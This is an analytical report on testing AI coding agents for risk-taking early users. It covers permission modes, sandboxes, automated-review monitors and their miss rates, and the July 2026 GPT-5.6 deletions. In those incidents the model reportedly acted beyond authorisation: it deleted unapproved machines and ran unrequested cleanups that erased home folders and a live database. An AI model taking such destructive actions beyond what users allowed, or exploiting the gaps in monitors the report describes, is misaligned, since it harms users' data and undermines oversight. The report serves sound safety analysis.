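# Testing AI agents for the risk-taking users who adopt them first

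## Agent permissions and the case for testing on early users

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, such as running commands or editing files, over many steps. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. Both began as tools for programmers, and both can work directly on a user's laptop, where they can access most of what the user can. Users choose how closely to supervise them, and some choose not to supervise them at all. The argument for testing with early users in mind is that the first people to adopt an agent are also the most likely to run it unprotected, so a developer who tests for the average user will overlook the cases where a serious loss is most likely.

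### How a command reaches the computer

A language model produces only text. When an agent "uses a tool", as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam explain in *From model to agent* (2026), the model proposes the step but cannot carry it out. The harness, which is the software around the model, passes the model's commands to the computer and applies permission rules. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

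Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, traces a user's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Before the model receives the request, the harness puts it into a longer text, the prompt, which also contains standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, and the current folder. One of the tools is `shell`, which takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The model first replies with a request to call `shell` with `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. The harness passes the command to the shell, the program that runs typed commands, then adds the printed text to the prompt and sends it back to the model. The loop repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message to the user and no further tool call.

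The note about permissions in that prompt is only an instruction to the model. A hard limit has to act later, after the model requests a command and before the shell runs it. That limit may have gaps. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers Codex's own shell tool, but tools a user adds from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Where no limit applies, the command runs with the user's rights. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command the user could.

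### What each permission mode does with a mistaken deletion

Suppose a user asks a model to delete some temporary files, and it mistakenly requests a command that would delete the user's whole home folder, including documents, photographs, settings and keys.

With approval prompts, the harness shows the user a command and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code's Manual mode works this way for most edits and shell commands. The prompts protect users only as much as users pay attention to them, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands should be approved. But someone who has approved forty harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one closely.

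A sandbox is a technical limit on which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* treats it as a separate control from the approval policy. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain that the sandbox determines what the agent can touch, while the approval policy determines when it must ask. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), Codex can by default read anywhere but write only in the project folder and a temporary folder, and it has no network access. The operating system enforces these limits, so the deletion of the home folder fails even if nobody is watching.

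OpenAI's *Permissions* counts deleting as a form of writing, so a sandbox that lets Codex write to the project folder also lets it delete files there. Codex used to offer a policy that asked before every change, even inside the sandbox, but Vaughan reports that OpenAI retired it in August 2026. The replacement asks only before the agent goes beyond the sandbox, unless the user writes rules for particular commands. Without such rules, Codex can mistakenly delete project files without a prompt, although OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the folder that holds the project's saved history as read-only. Sandboxes also tend to restrict reading less than writing. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on a computer, however the user had configured it.

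In automated review, a second model, instead of the user, approves or refuses the agent's riskier actions. Codex uses it for actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and after four of the seven refusals the agent found a safer route.

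Claude Code's version, auto mode, does not require a sandbox, though a user can combine the two. Anthropic made it the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. The harness first applies any rules the user has written, then allows most file reads and project edits, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewing model. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's prose or the contents of files the agent has read. The agent's justifications, or instructions an attacker has planted in a file, therefore cannot directly influence its decision.

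Automated review still lets some dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's authorisation, and it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had typed as consent. "Clean up the PR", for instance, does not authorise overwriting a project's history. The 17% figure is a rough estimate because the sample was small, and Anthropic has since moved to a newer reviewing model. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of broadly similar synthetic cases.

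Full access removes all of this. The agent runs any command with the user's own rights, without a sandbox or approval prompts, so a command to delete the home folder takes effect as soon as the shell receives it. OpenAI marks the mode "not recommended". Trębacz and colleagues note that the remaining safeguard is the model's training to follow policy. Claude Code's nearest equivalent, `bypassPermissions`, keeps one check. If the harness recognises that a command would delete the home folder, it prompts the user and refuses the command after two minutes without an answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the check misses some commands, and users can switch it off.

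### The same mistake on two machines

A container is a sealed-off environment with its own file system that a user can quickly create and throw away. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages and that can't access the user's machine. If an agent deletes the home folder in one of these containers, it destroys a copy of the project and some installed tools. The user can open a new container, having lost a little time and any work the agent hadn't saved elsewhere.

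On a laptop, the same command under full access reaches the real home folder. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, explains that desktop operating systems separate user accounts, but in practice people do all their work under a single account, which leaves much of it exposed. There is no good way to give an agent access to everything on the machine except the password manager, the bank and a few stored keys.

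Undo features help less than a newcomer might expect. Claude Code copies a file before editing it so the user can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic cautions that this does not cover changes made by shell commands. If the agent deletes a file through the shell, the user cannot recover it by rewinding. The agent can also delete backups on a drive that is plugged in.

The size of the loss thus depends on the agent's whole configuration: its permission mode, sandbox, machine, reachable data and backups. The worrying case is the unprotected configuration, in which the agent runs with full access on a machine that holds the user's own data and no backup is out of its reach. Full access alone does not make a configuration unprotected. OpenAI even suggests it inside a container that already provides the isolation, though a malicious project could still steal whatever the container holds.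 Counting the people who use full access will therefore overstate how many could lose their files.

### What a proportionate test would miss

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for testing. Suppose a model requests the mistaken deletion once in every 1,000 sessions, and 2% of real sessions run in an unprotected configuration. Over a million sessions, the model makes the mistake about 1,000 times. About 980 of those mistakes do little harm, but the other 20 wipe out somebody's files.

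The deployment distribution is the mix of tasks and configurations the model meets in real use, here 98% protected sessions and 2% unprotected. The test distribution is the mix the developer tests it on. The tail is the small share of use in which rare but severe losses occur, here the unprotected 2%. A developer who runs 1,000 test sessions in the same proportions as real use will run only 20 unprotected, and has about a 2% chance of seeing the mistake at least once in those 20. If the developer instead runs all 1,000 sessions in a mock-up of the unprotected configuration, the chance rises to 63%.

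However, if the mistake is equally common in every configuration, 1,000 sessions in a container also give a 63% chance of observing it, and the developer only has to recognise that a deletion which is harmless there would be ruinous on a laptop. Tests in unprotected configurations are worth the extra trouble if the model behaves differently in them, or if graders overlook mistakes that do no harm in a container. Different behaviour is quite plausible, because Codex's prompt describes the permissions in force and so changes under full access. Full access also removes the reviewer's denials, which can redirect the agent. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of them.

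### The argument in premises

The case for testing on early users, meaning people who adopt a product or a new model soon after release, then runs like this:

1. Early users choose riskier configurations than later users do.
2. Failures do most harm in those configurations.
3. Tests before release under-represent those configurations.

Conclusion: developers should weight their tests, their defaults and the stages of their releases towards early users.

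The claim about harm follows almost directly from how permissions work. It also fits OpenAI's finding that file deletions by its GPT-5.6 model in July 2026 happened mostly when the model had full access and no sandbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). The claim holds better for deletion than for theft, because a stolen password does the same damage whether it came from a laptop or a container.

There is also direct support for the claim that tests miss dangerous cases. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's internal traffic "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios", and they used synthetic cases to fill the gap. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI has its employees run Codex inside a bounded environment, with automated review for certain requests that cross the boundary. Their sessions are therefore a poor guide to those of a hobbyist who has turned off these safeguards.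 Still, this is evidence about one company's internal traffic, and a developer who writes good synthetic tests can correct for the undersampling without recruiting early users.

The premise that early users take more risks is the weakest of the three. Trębacz and colleagues report that constant prompts frustrate people, who respond by switching to full access or by writing very broad exceptions. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with `python`, which lets through nearly anything. But this frustration comes from heavy use, so it would apply equally to someone who adopted the product late and now relies on it all day. Usage data would be needed to show what share of users remove the prompts, and when. The effect may also be weakening, because automated review cuts the number of stops in Codex by a factor of roughly 200, which gives people less reason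 to remove the safeguards. Claude Code's defaults have also changed from manual prompts in its first months to review by a model, so on that measure people who install it now start with less human oversight, without having chosen it.

### Three meanings of "early"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "early", which can mean early in a product's life, in the first days of a new model, or early in one person's experience.

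"Early adopters" usually means people who install an agent early in its life, when few others have heard of it. The premise about risky configurations fits this group most naturally, because they tend to be technically confident and willing to tolerate unpolished software.

The first people to use a new model may be long-time users of an established product. Codex's command-line version had been available for over a year when GPT-5.6 deleted files in it. People who switch to a new model right away encounter its faults before the developer has had a chance to fix them, which is a reason to care about these users even if their configurations are no riskier than anyone else's.

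If "early" refers to how long, or for how many sessions, one person has used the product, the premise that early users take more risks could easily be backwards. A novice may approve a command without understanding it, but is also less likely to know how to turn the safeguards off. In Claude Code, a user has to enable `bypassPermissions` with a launch flag or a setting and then accept a warning. After that, the harness saves the answer and skips the warning in later sessions. Users accumulate choices like this as they gain experience.

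A programmer who installed Claude Code in its first month and tries every new model on release day adopts both the product and its models early, but is now a long-time user. An accountant who installs it this week comes to both late and is a new user. Evidence about new accounts therefore can't be used to draw conclusions about people like the programmer, and a study that mixes the two groups could find no effect of being early.

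### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The argument also supports two different recommendations. The stronger is that developers should test on early users instead of the average user. The weaker is that they should test on both early users and a representative sample, and look at each group's results separately.

The strong conclusion goes against the usual advice. Forrester, a consultancy, recommends testing agents on a representative sample and warns that eager volunteers do not represent the average user. That is sound advice for judging whether an agent is useful, but when the aim is to find severe losses, the volunteers' eagerness may be what makes them informative. To drop the average user altogether, though, a developer would need to believe that most of the loss falls on early users. In the invented example, if every mistake causes some loss, the unprotected 2% would account for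 most of the total only if an unprotected session lost more than 49 times as much as an ordinary one. Erasing a home folder might well be that much worse, but a leaked password or a wrecked project folder might not be, and both of those can happen to people who never changed the default settings.

The weak conclusion requires only that early users differ enough from the rest that an average across all users would not show what happens to them. If they turn out not to differ, a developer who followed the weak conclusion has wasted some test runs, while one who followed the strong conclusion has neglected most of the user base for nothing. Testing each group separately is also easier than setting separate defaults for each group. A default mode strict enough for the most reckless user interrupts everyone else, and Trębacz and colleagues blame interruptions for driving people to full access.

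## The GPT-5.6 file deletions of July 2026

In July 2026, within days of OpenAI's general release of GPT-5.6, several developers reported that the model had deleted files or databases they had not asked it to touch. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI had already published test results on this kind of behaviour and later described the configuration in which most of the deletions happened.

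### What OpenAI disclosed before the deletions

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI announced them on 26 June and published a system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests. At the US government's request, OpenAI first limited access to a small group of partners, around 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. General release followed on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched an agent for documents and spreadsheets the same day, running on the new model. The model's users were therefore no longer mainly programmers.

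The summary of OpenAI's June *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) already acknowledged that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, explains how OpenAI measured this. OpenAI had both models continue real coding sessions from its own staff (a method called deployment simulation) and used a monitoring model to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers misbehaviour that would probably surprise a reasonable user and draw strong objections, such as erasing cloud data without asking, switching off monitoring or sending sensitive data to unapproved services. Severity 4 applies only to actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI saw none from Sol.

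Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found a similar increase when it monitored its staff's actual use. The card plots the rates but doesn't state them in the text. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) puts them at 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. Severity 3 also covers actions such as unapproved uploads, so 0.019% is not the chance that Sol deletes something, although Vaughan calls it the rate of destructive behaviour. OpenAI also graded whole turns, which can each contain many actions, so the rates don't support Vaughan's claim that someone whose agent takes thousands of actions a day would almost certainly suffer a destructive event within a week.

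One of OpenAI's examples involves a user who authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines, labelled 1, 2 and 3 in the card. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected. OpenAI attributes such cases to overeagerness and to the model's tendency to assume that anything the user has not clearly forbidden is allowed. Prompts that urge the model to persist can make this worse. OpenAI advised users to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks.

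A separate test measured whether the models could finish a coding task without overwriting changes that the testers had planted in the project. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding this, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. If the score is a simple share of cases, failures rose from 12 in 100 to 17 in 100. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions to prevent such overwriting, and it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. Luna scored lower than Sol, at 0.73, yet the best-known deletions all involved Sol. People may have given Sol the longer and riskier jobs, and the test may also be a poor guide to deletions outside a project.

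OpenAI cautioned that results from internal sessions do not directly measure safety outside the company, because internal and external use differ. OpenAI's staff often choose the highest reasoning settings, which the company suspects make overreach more common, so the internal rate may be too high for ordinary users. But staff also work in a bounded environment, which probably limits the damage, so the internal results may understate the harm elsewhere.

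### Three users and what they lost

Matt Shumer, an AI investor and founder, lost most of the files in his Mac's home folder on 10 July, the day after general release. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), he was using Codex in Ultra mode, in which Sol divides a task among several subagents. During a cleanup, a subagent that was supposed to review the work substituted the wrong path and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. This command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the Trash. Shumer stopped the deletion partway through.

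Three days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a production database, the live database that an application's customers depend on. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026) records that he had asked only for seed data, which is made-up data for trying out a program on his own machine. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup that emptied the table of users and every table linked to it. The project's test settings pointed to the live database instead of a disposable copy, so a person running the same tests might well have done the same damage.

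*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes what happened to a third developer, Joey Kudish. Sol finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he had not requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home folder. Kudish recovered using his backups.

Shumer acknowledged using full access. Lemos was also using it, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, but neither Ticong nor the AI Incident Database confirms this.

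| User | What the agent deleted | Permission mode | Subagent involved | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumer | Most of a home folder | Full access | Yes | Not reported |
| Lemos | Tables in a live database | Full access, according to it-daily | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kudish | Files in a home folder | Not reported | Yes | Yes, files recovered |

Only Shumer's case comes close to the unprotected configuration, and even there it is unclear whether he had a backup. Subagents appear in these three cases as often as full access does. A subagent works from whatever its parent agent passes on, so errors in file paths can arise when the parent hands over a task. Three cases are too few to establish that such errors contributed to the deletions, but a test that used full access with a single agent could miss them.

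Losing a database also differs from losing the files on a laptop. Lemos was exposed because the agent had access to the database's address, and running the agent in a disposable container would not have helped if the container held the same address and had internet access. A copy of his laptop would not have restored the data, and his customers lost data too. Approval prompts might also have failed, since a request to run a project's tests looks harmless. Codex's default sandbox would probably have stopped the agent, because it blocks network access.

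Backups of a database can be as exposed as the database itself. Arthur's *How Cursor with Claude Opus Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds* describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's agent deleted the production database and the storage volume's backups together.

### How a temporary folder became the home folder

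On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful" of reports of deleted files. In the statement, which Willison reproduces, he said the deletions most commonly occurred with full access, no sandbox and no automated review. He traced the mistake to the `HOME` environment variable.

`HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that the shell passes to the programs it starts. It normally holds the location of the user's home folder, where programs keep their settings and temporary data. A programmer who wants to run a test without disturbing those settings can point `HOME` at an empty temporary folder first. The dangerous sequence therefore begins with something that can be a sensible precaution:

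1. The model creates a temporary folder, say `/tmp/test`, and tries to set `HOME` to that location.
2. It runs its commands, expecting programs to write their files there.
3. It cleans up by asking the shell to delete whatever folder `HOME` refers to, with a command such as `rm -rf "$HOME"`.
4. `HOME` still holds its original value, or holds it again, so the shell fills in the real home folder and deletes it.

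Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake" but did not explain why `HOME` would have the wrong value in the last step. Two ordinary features of shells could cause it. A new value lasts only as long as the shell in which the model set it, so if the harness starts a fresh shell for the cleanup, `HOME` points to the user's real home directory again. Or the model may put both steps on one line, as in `HOME=/tmp/test rm -rf "$HOME"`, and the shell fills in the old value before it applies the new one.

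Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* describes the model as accidentally clearing the variable. The files are lost when the model deletes the folder the variable refers to, since clearing the variable alone would delete nothing.

Codex's default sandbox would have blocked this command. The automated reviewer should also have refused it, which Sottiaux pointed out is part of its purpose, but the reviewer is less dependable than the sandbox. Vaughan describes a case from April 2026 in which a Codex user's agent decided that a rewrite was complete enough to start cleaning up, and the automated reviewer approved the command that deleted the project. On 13 July OpenAI also had to reverse a faulty change to the reviewer's instructions.

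Vaughan claims that every reported deletion happened in full access without a sandbox. OpenAI's Sottiaux wrote only that this was the most common situation, and Kudish's permission mode is unknown.

The system card only partly predicted these incidents, though commentators have treated it as a prediction of them. When Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines, it chose targets that the user had not authorised. When it deleted a home folder through `HOME`, it was trying to delete something else. Training a model to respect the user's permission more closely would not necessarily teach it how shells handle variables. The two faults can combine. In Kudish's case, the model overreached by starting a cleanup that had not been requested, and it got the path wrong while doing so. The `HOME` mistake does not explain Lemos's loss.

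### The fixes and the promised post-mortem

On the day of Sottiaux's statement, OpenAI released a version of Codex's command-line tool that recognises more ways of writing a forced deletion. Vaughan says the release came two days after the first reports, but Shumer had lost his files six days before it. Vaughan also says the older version blocked `rm -rf` whatever the user's approval settings, which is hard to reconcile with Shumer losing his files to that command.

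According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux promised that OpenAI would also revise the developer message (the standing instructions it gives the model), steer more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness. A detailed post-mortem would follow within days.

In *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update dated 6 August, OpenAI announced a new version of Sol for ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex. Codex users were still running that version almost four weeks after Shumer's loss, so any added protection had to come mainly from the model's instructions and the harness.

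Reports of more extensive changes appeared later in August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* describes an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, stronger automated checks on risky deletions and additional safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays a report by The Decoder, adds that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion before proceeding. Both accounts are secondhand and may summarise the promised post-mortem, but neither gives the number of people affected or explains why `HOME` had the wrong value. In late August, the sections on data destruction and coding agents in OpenAI's online system card still did not mention the incidents, although the company had added dated material elsewhere in the card.

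Renascence also reports that OpenAI removed a way that full access could be switched on by accident. If that is accurate, some of the people who lost files in full access may not have chosen to run without safeguards.

### Which premises the case supports

The case is good evidence for the premise that failures do most harm in risky configurations, at least for deletions on the user's own machine. The default sandbox blocks the same `HOME` mistake that erases a home folder outside it. The case does not show that the model makes the mistake more often under full access. Users have nothing to report when a command is blocked, so OpenAI would hear mainly about the unprotected cases even if the mistake were equally common in every configuration.

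The July reports offer almost no evidence that early users choose riskier configurations. All three came within a week of general release, when everyone using GPT-5.6 was an early user, and OpenAI then changed the product, so later users faced different conditions. The victims were early to the model, but they had used others before it. Shumer had already tested Sol by release day, and Lemos wrote that no other model had ever done this to him. Incidents involving prominent people are also more likely to become widely known, and Shumer's post drew 4.5 million views.

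Earlier losses came from a wider range of people. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes a March report that GPT-5.4, running with full access, deleted files across a computer. Another poster had turned on full access because the agent could create files in the sandbox only by running Python scripts, and lost about 240 GB. A third, apparently a college student, lost 700 GB after asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in one project. A new subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan recovered their files from a networked drive and a synchronised copy, but another user lost dozens of projects that had no backup. Other companies' agents make similar mistakes. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation that Claude Code had added the symbol for the home folder to the end of a list of folders to delete.

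People chose to post these complaints, and most of the posters don't say how long they had used the product. The complaints do show that the problem predates GPT-5.6 and that a user can end up granting full access while trying to get past an obstacle. According to OpenAI's documentation for an earlier model, users can approve full access when a command fails in the sandbox. A user who does this may care about their files as much as any other user.

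The deletions give moderate support to the premise that tests before release under-represent dangerous configurations. OpenAI's data-destruction test concerned changes planted inside a project, and its simulation used sessions from its own staff. A wiped home folder does not appear in either set of published results. But OpenAI may have seen the `HOME` mistake internally and judged it too rare to report. Once the mistake is known, a tester can reproduce it with a mock home folder and no real users.

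Sottiaux wrote that the deletions happen "extremely rarely", but OpenAI has not published the number of sessions, so their rate is unknown. If "a handful" means five, 10,000 full-access sessions by then would imply one reported deletion in 2,000 sessions, which is alarming, while 10 million would imply one in 2 million. Incident trackers don't provide the rate either. The four reports that the AI Incident Database lists for each of its two cases are news articles, not victims. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) refers to users affected "globally", but an AI system generated that summary from press coverage.

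The share of sessions run in full access also matters. If 80% of all Codex sessions ran that way, there would be about a one in three chance of all five deletions happening in full access even if the setting made no difference. If the share were 5%, the same five cases would be very strong evidence that full access makes deletions more likely.

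## Who turns safeguards off, and when

In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, which runs without prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If Codex users chose full access just as often and the setting had no effect on deletions, the probability that five deletions would all happen in full access would be about 1 in 1,000, so the July pattern would be hard to dismiss as chance. But Codex users may behave differently. The Claude Code figure also covers all users, so it doesn't show whether those who bypass prompts adopted the product early, as the argument's first premise requires.

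### Approvals and interruptions as users gain experience

The most direct evidence on timing comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic used an automated tool to analyse millions of interactions, because its privacy rules stop staff from inspecting the conversations. Across all interactive Claude Code use by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, it measured how often they used full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without any manual approval. They used it roughly 20% of the time when they had fewer than 50 sessions, and over 40% of the time by 750 sessions.

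Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust. It adds that Claude Code at the time asked for approval of each action by default, so part of the rise may be users eventually changing the settings to suit their preferences.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

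That is only partly reassuring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic lists five reasons, and none of them is to stop a dangerous command. Interrupting also works only when the damage is slow. It can't undo a password leak, and Shumer lost most of his files even though he stopped the deletion partway through.

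### Changed habits or different people

The study appeared 152 days after the sign-up cutoff, so users who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keen on auto-approval from the start.

To see how much this could matter, suppose 85% of new users are casual and auto-approve 15% of their sessions, while the other 15% are enthusiasts who auto-approve 45%. New users would average about 20%. If only the enthusiasts reached 750 sessions, the rate at that point would be 45%, even though nobody had changed their habits. Timing could also contribute to the increase, because nobody could have reached 750 sessions until late in the period, when people had newer models and perhaps more reason to trust them.

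Which explanation is right matters a lot for testing. If people loosen their safeguards with practice, an accountant who installs an agent next year will eventually do the same, and early users just do it sooner. If the enthusiasts were different from the start, and enthusiasts also tend to adopt products first, then the premise that early users take more risks is roughly correct. Anthropic could find out by following the same accounts over time and by comparing people who signed up in different months but had completed the same number of sessions, but the published curve includes neither analysis.

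Some people seem to become less careful with practice. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely.

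The sign-up cutoff also excludes Claude Code's first users, the people the premise is mainly about. The tool had been available for months by 19 September 2025, so they do not appear in the curve, and the study cannot show whether they are bolder than people who adopted it a year later.

### Expertise at the task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at a different kind of experience, the user's expertise at the task. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise based on how precisely they framed instructions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them.

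A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with twelve for an expert. The gap appeared in every kind of work. Each step up the five-level expertise scale added about 9% more actions, after controlling for month, occupation, model family, and the type and value of the task.

The ratings are specific to the task, so someone can be rated an expert on their first day with the product. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. An accountant like this who adopts the agent late might still give it long stretches of work from the start. But the study did not record permission modes, and a chain of twelve actions could include several approvals.

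Experienced users could interrupt more turns than new users and still check a smaller share of what the agent does. If long-time users' turns contain twelve actions, as experts' turns do, interrupting 9% of turns works out at 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions. For new users with five-action turns, interrupting 5% of turns works out at one per 100 actions. This is only an illustration, because long-time users are not necessarily experts.

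Sessions rated intermediate or higher in expertise ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, against 15% for those rated novice. Verified success means there was evidence such as passing tests or saved work, but a session's tests can pass even after the agent has deleted something it shouldn't have. During the study, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in that kind of work can easily affect things outside the project folder.

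### How many people have loosened the rules

Loosened rules are now common. In its June 2026 figures, Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either used `bypassPermissions` or told the harness not to ask again about a shell command. That percentage combines two very different choices, because waiving the prompt for one harmless command removes much less protection than switching off all prompts.

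Almost half of active command-line users (49.5%) had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python (both apparently shares of all active users). A rule that allows Python lets a script delete files without a prompt, even though a plain `rm` command would still trigger one.

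A setting's share of sessions can differ a lot from its share of users. Suppose a tenth of users each run ten times as many sessions as each of the other users. They would account for 53% of all sessions, and if they started half of theirs in `bypassPermissions` while nobody else used it, 26% of sessions would start that way. So the reported 25% could arise even if only one user in ten ran the agent without prompts. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual prompts with automated review as the default, so it had reason to emphasise how poorly prompts were working.

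Surveys reach users of several products but rely on self-reports. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, half of whom used agents daily, in August and September 2026. Among all respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files and 36% for accessing the internet or connected services. These percentages are rough because the researchers recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform and discarded 380 of 583 submissions as unreliable or ineligible.

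In the survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing or planning, explained only 2.1%. Most of the variation came from neither source, but on this evidence an AI developer would learn more from finding out who its users are than what they are working on.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported skipping close review more often for six of the seven types of action. People who follow news about agents closely probably overlap with early adopters,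 so the link between awareness and less review modestly supports the first premise. The same paper cites an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers that also offers modest support. It found that people with more AI experience and more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy. Neither survey measured when people adopted their tools relative to everyone else.

### Auto-approval inside a container

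None of these percentages measures the share of sessions run without protection, because some of the people who skip prompts work in containers. Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and several interviewees said they relied on a sandbox to limit what the agent could damage. One also relied on backups and on Git, which saves a project's history but can't restore files outside the project, such as photographs in a home folder.

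Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy developers granted in each activity with each of the safeguards they used, and found no significant association in any of the 110 pairs. This suggests that people who remove prompts may not be especially likely to set up containers. Developers who prefer isolation in principle may skip it when they are busy. Caution seems to depend on the setting, since 30.8% of Salerno's respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Personal projects are also more likely to be on a machine with family documents and no company backup.

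The 25% figure for sessions that start in `bypassPermissions` could also understate the risk, because it leaves out people who kept the prompts on but wrote a rule broad enough to let a destructive script run.

### The OpenClaw scans

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot and renamed it twice in January 2026. People install it on their own computer or a rented server and give it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can run shell commands and connect to email, calendars and other accounts.

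On an ordinary installation, a network setting safeguards OpenClaw's control page by allowing connections only from the machine it runs on. If the user or the installer changes this setting, the page becomes reachable from the internet, and anyone who gets past the password or access token can give the agent orders. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks, records that a researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages on 25 January. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications and obtained root access (unrestricted rights) inside the container that held the agent.

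Security companies then scanned the whole internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of exposed instances grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes daily scans by the security company Bitsight. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 exposed instances in the first 24 hours of scanning. Some press reports give 28,663 instead, which is the number of internet addresses those instances were using, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) relays a newer Censys count for the end of March.

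| Source | Date in 2026 | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Search for the title of the control page | 21,639 instances |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Daily scans of OpenClaw's default port | More than 30,000 distinct instances over the period |
| SecurityScorecard | Published 9 February | Page icons, security certificates and domain names | 40,214 instances |
| CyberDesserts, relaying Censys | 31 March | Fingerprinting of live responses | 63,070 instances |

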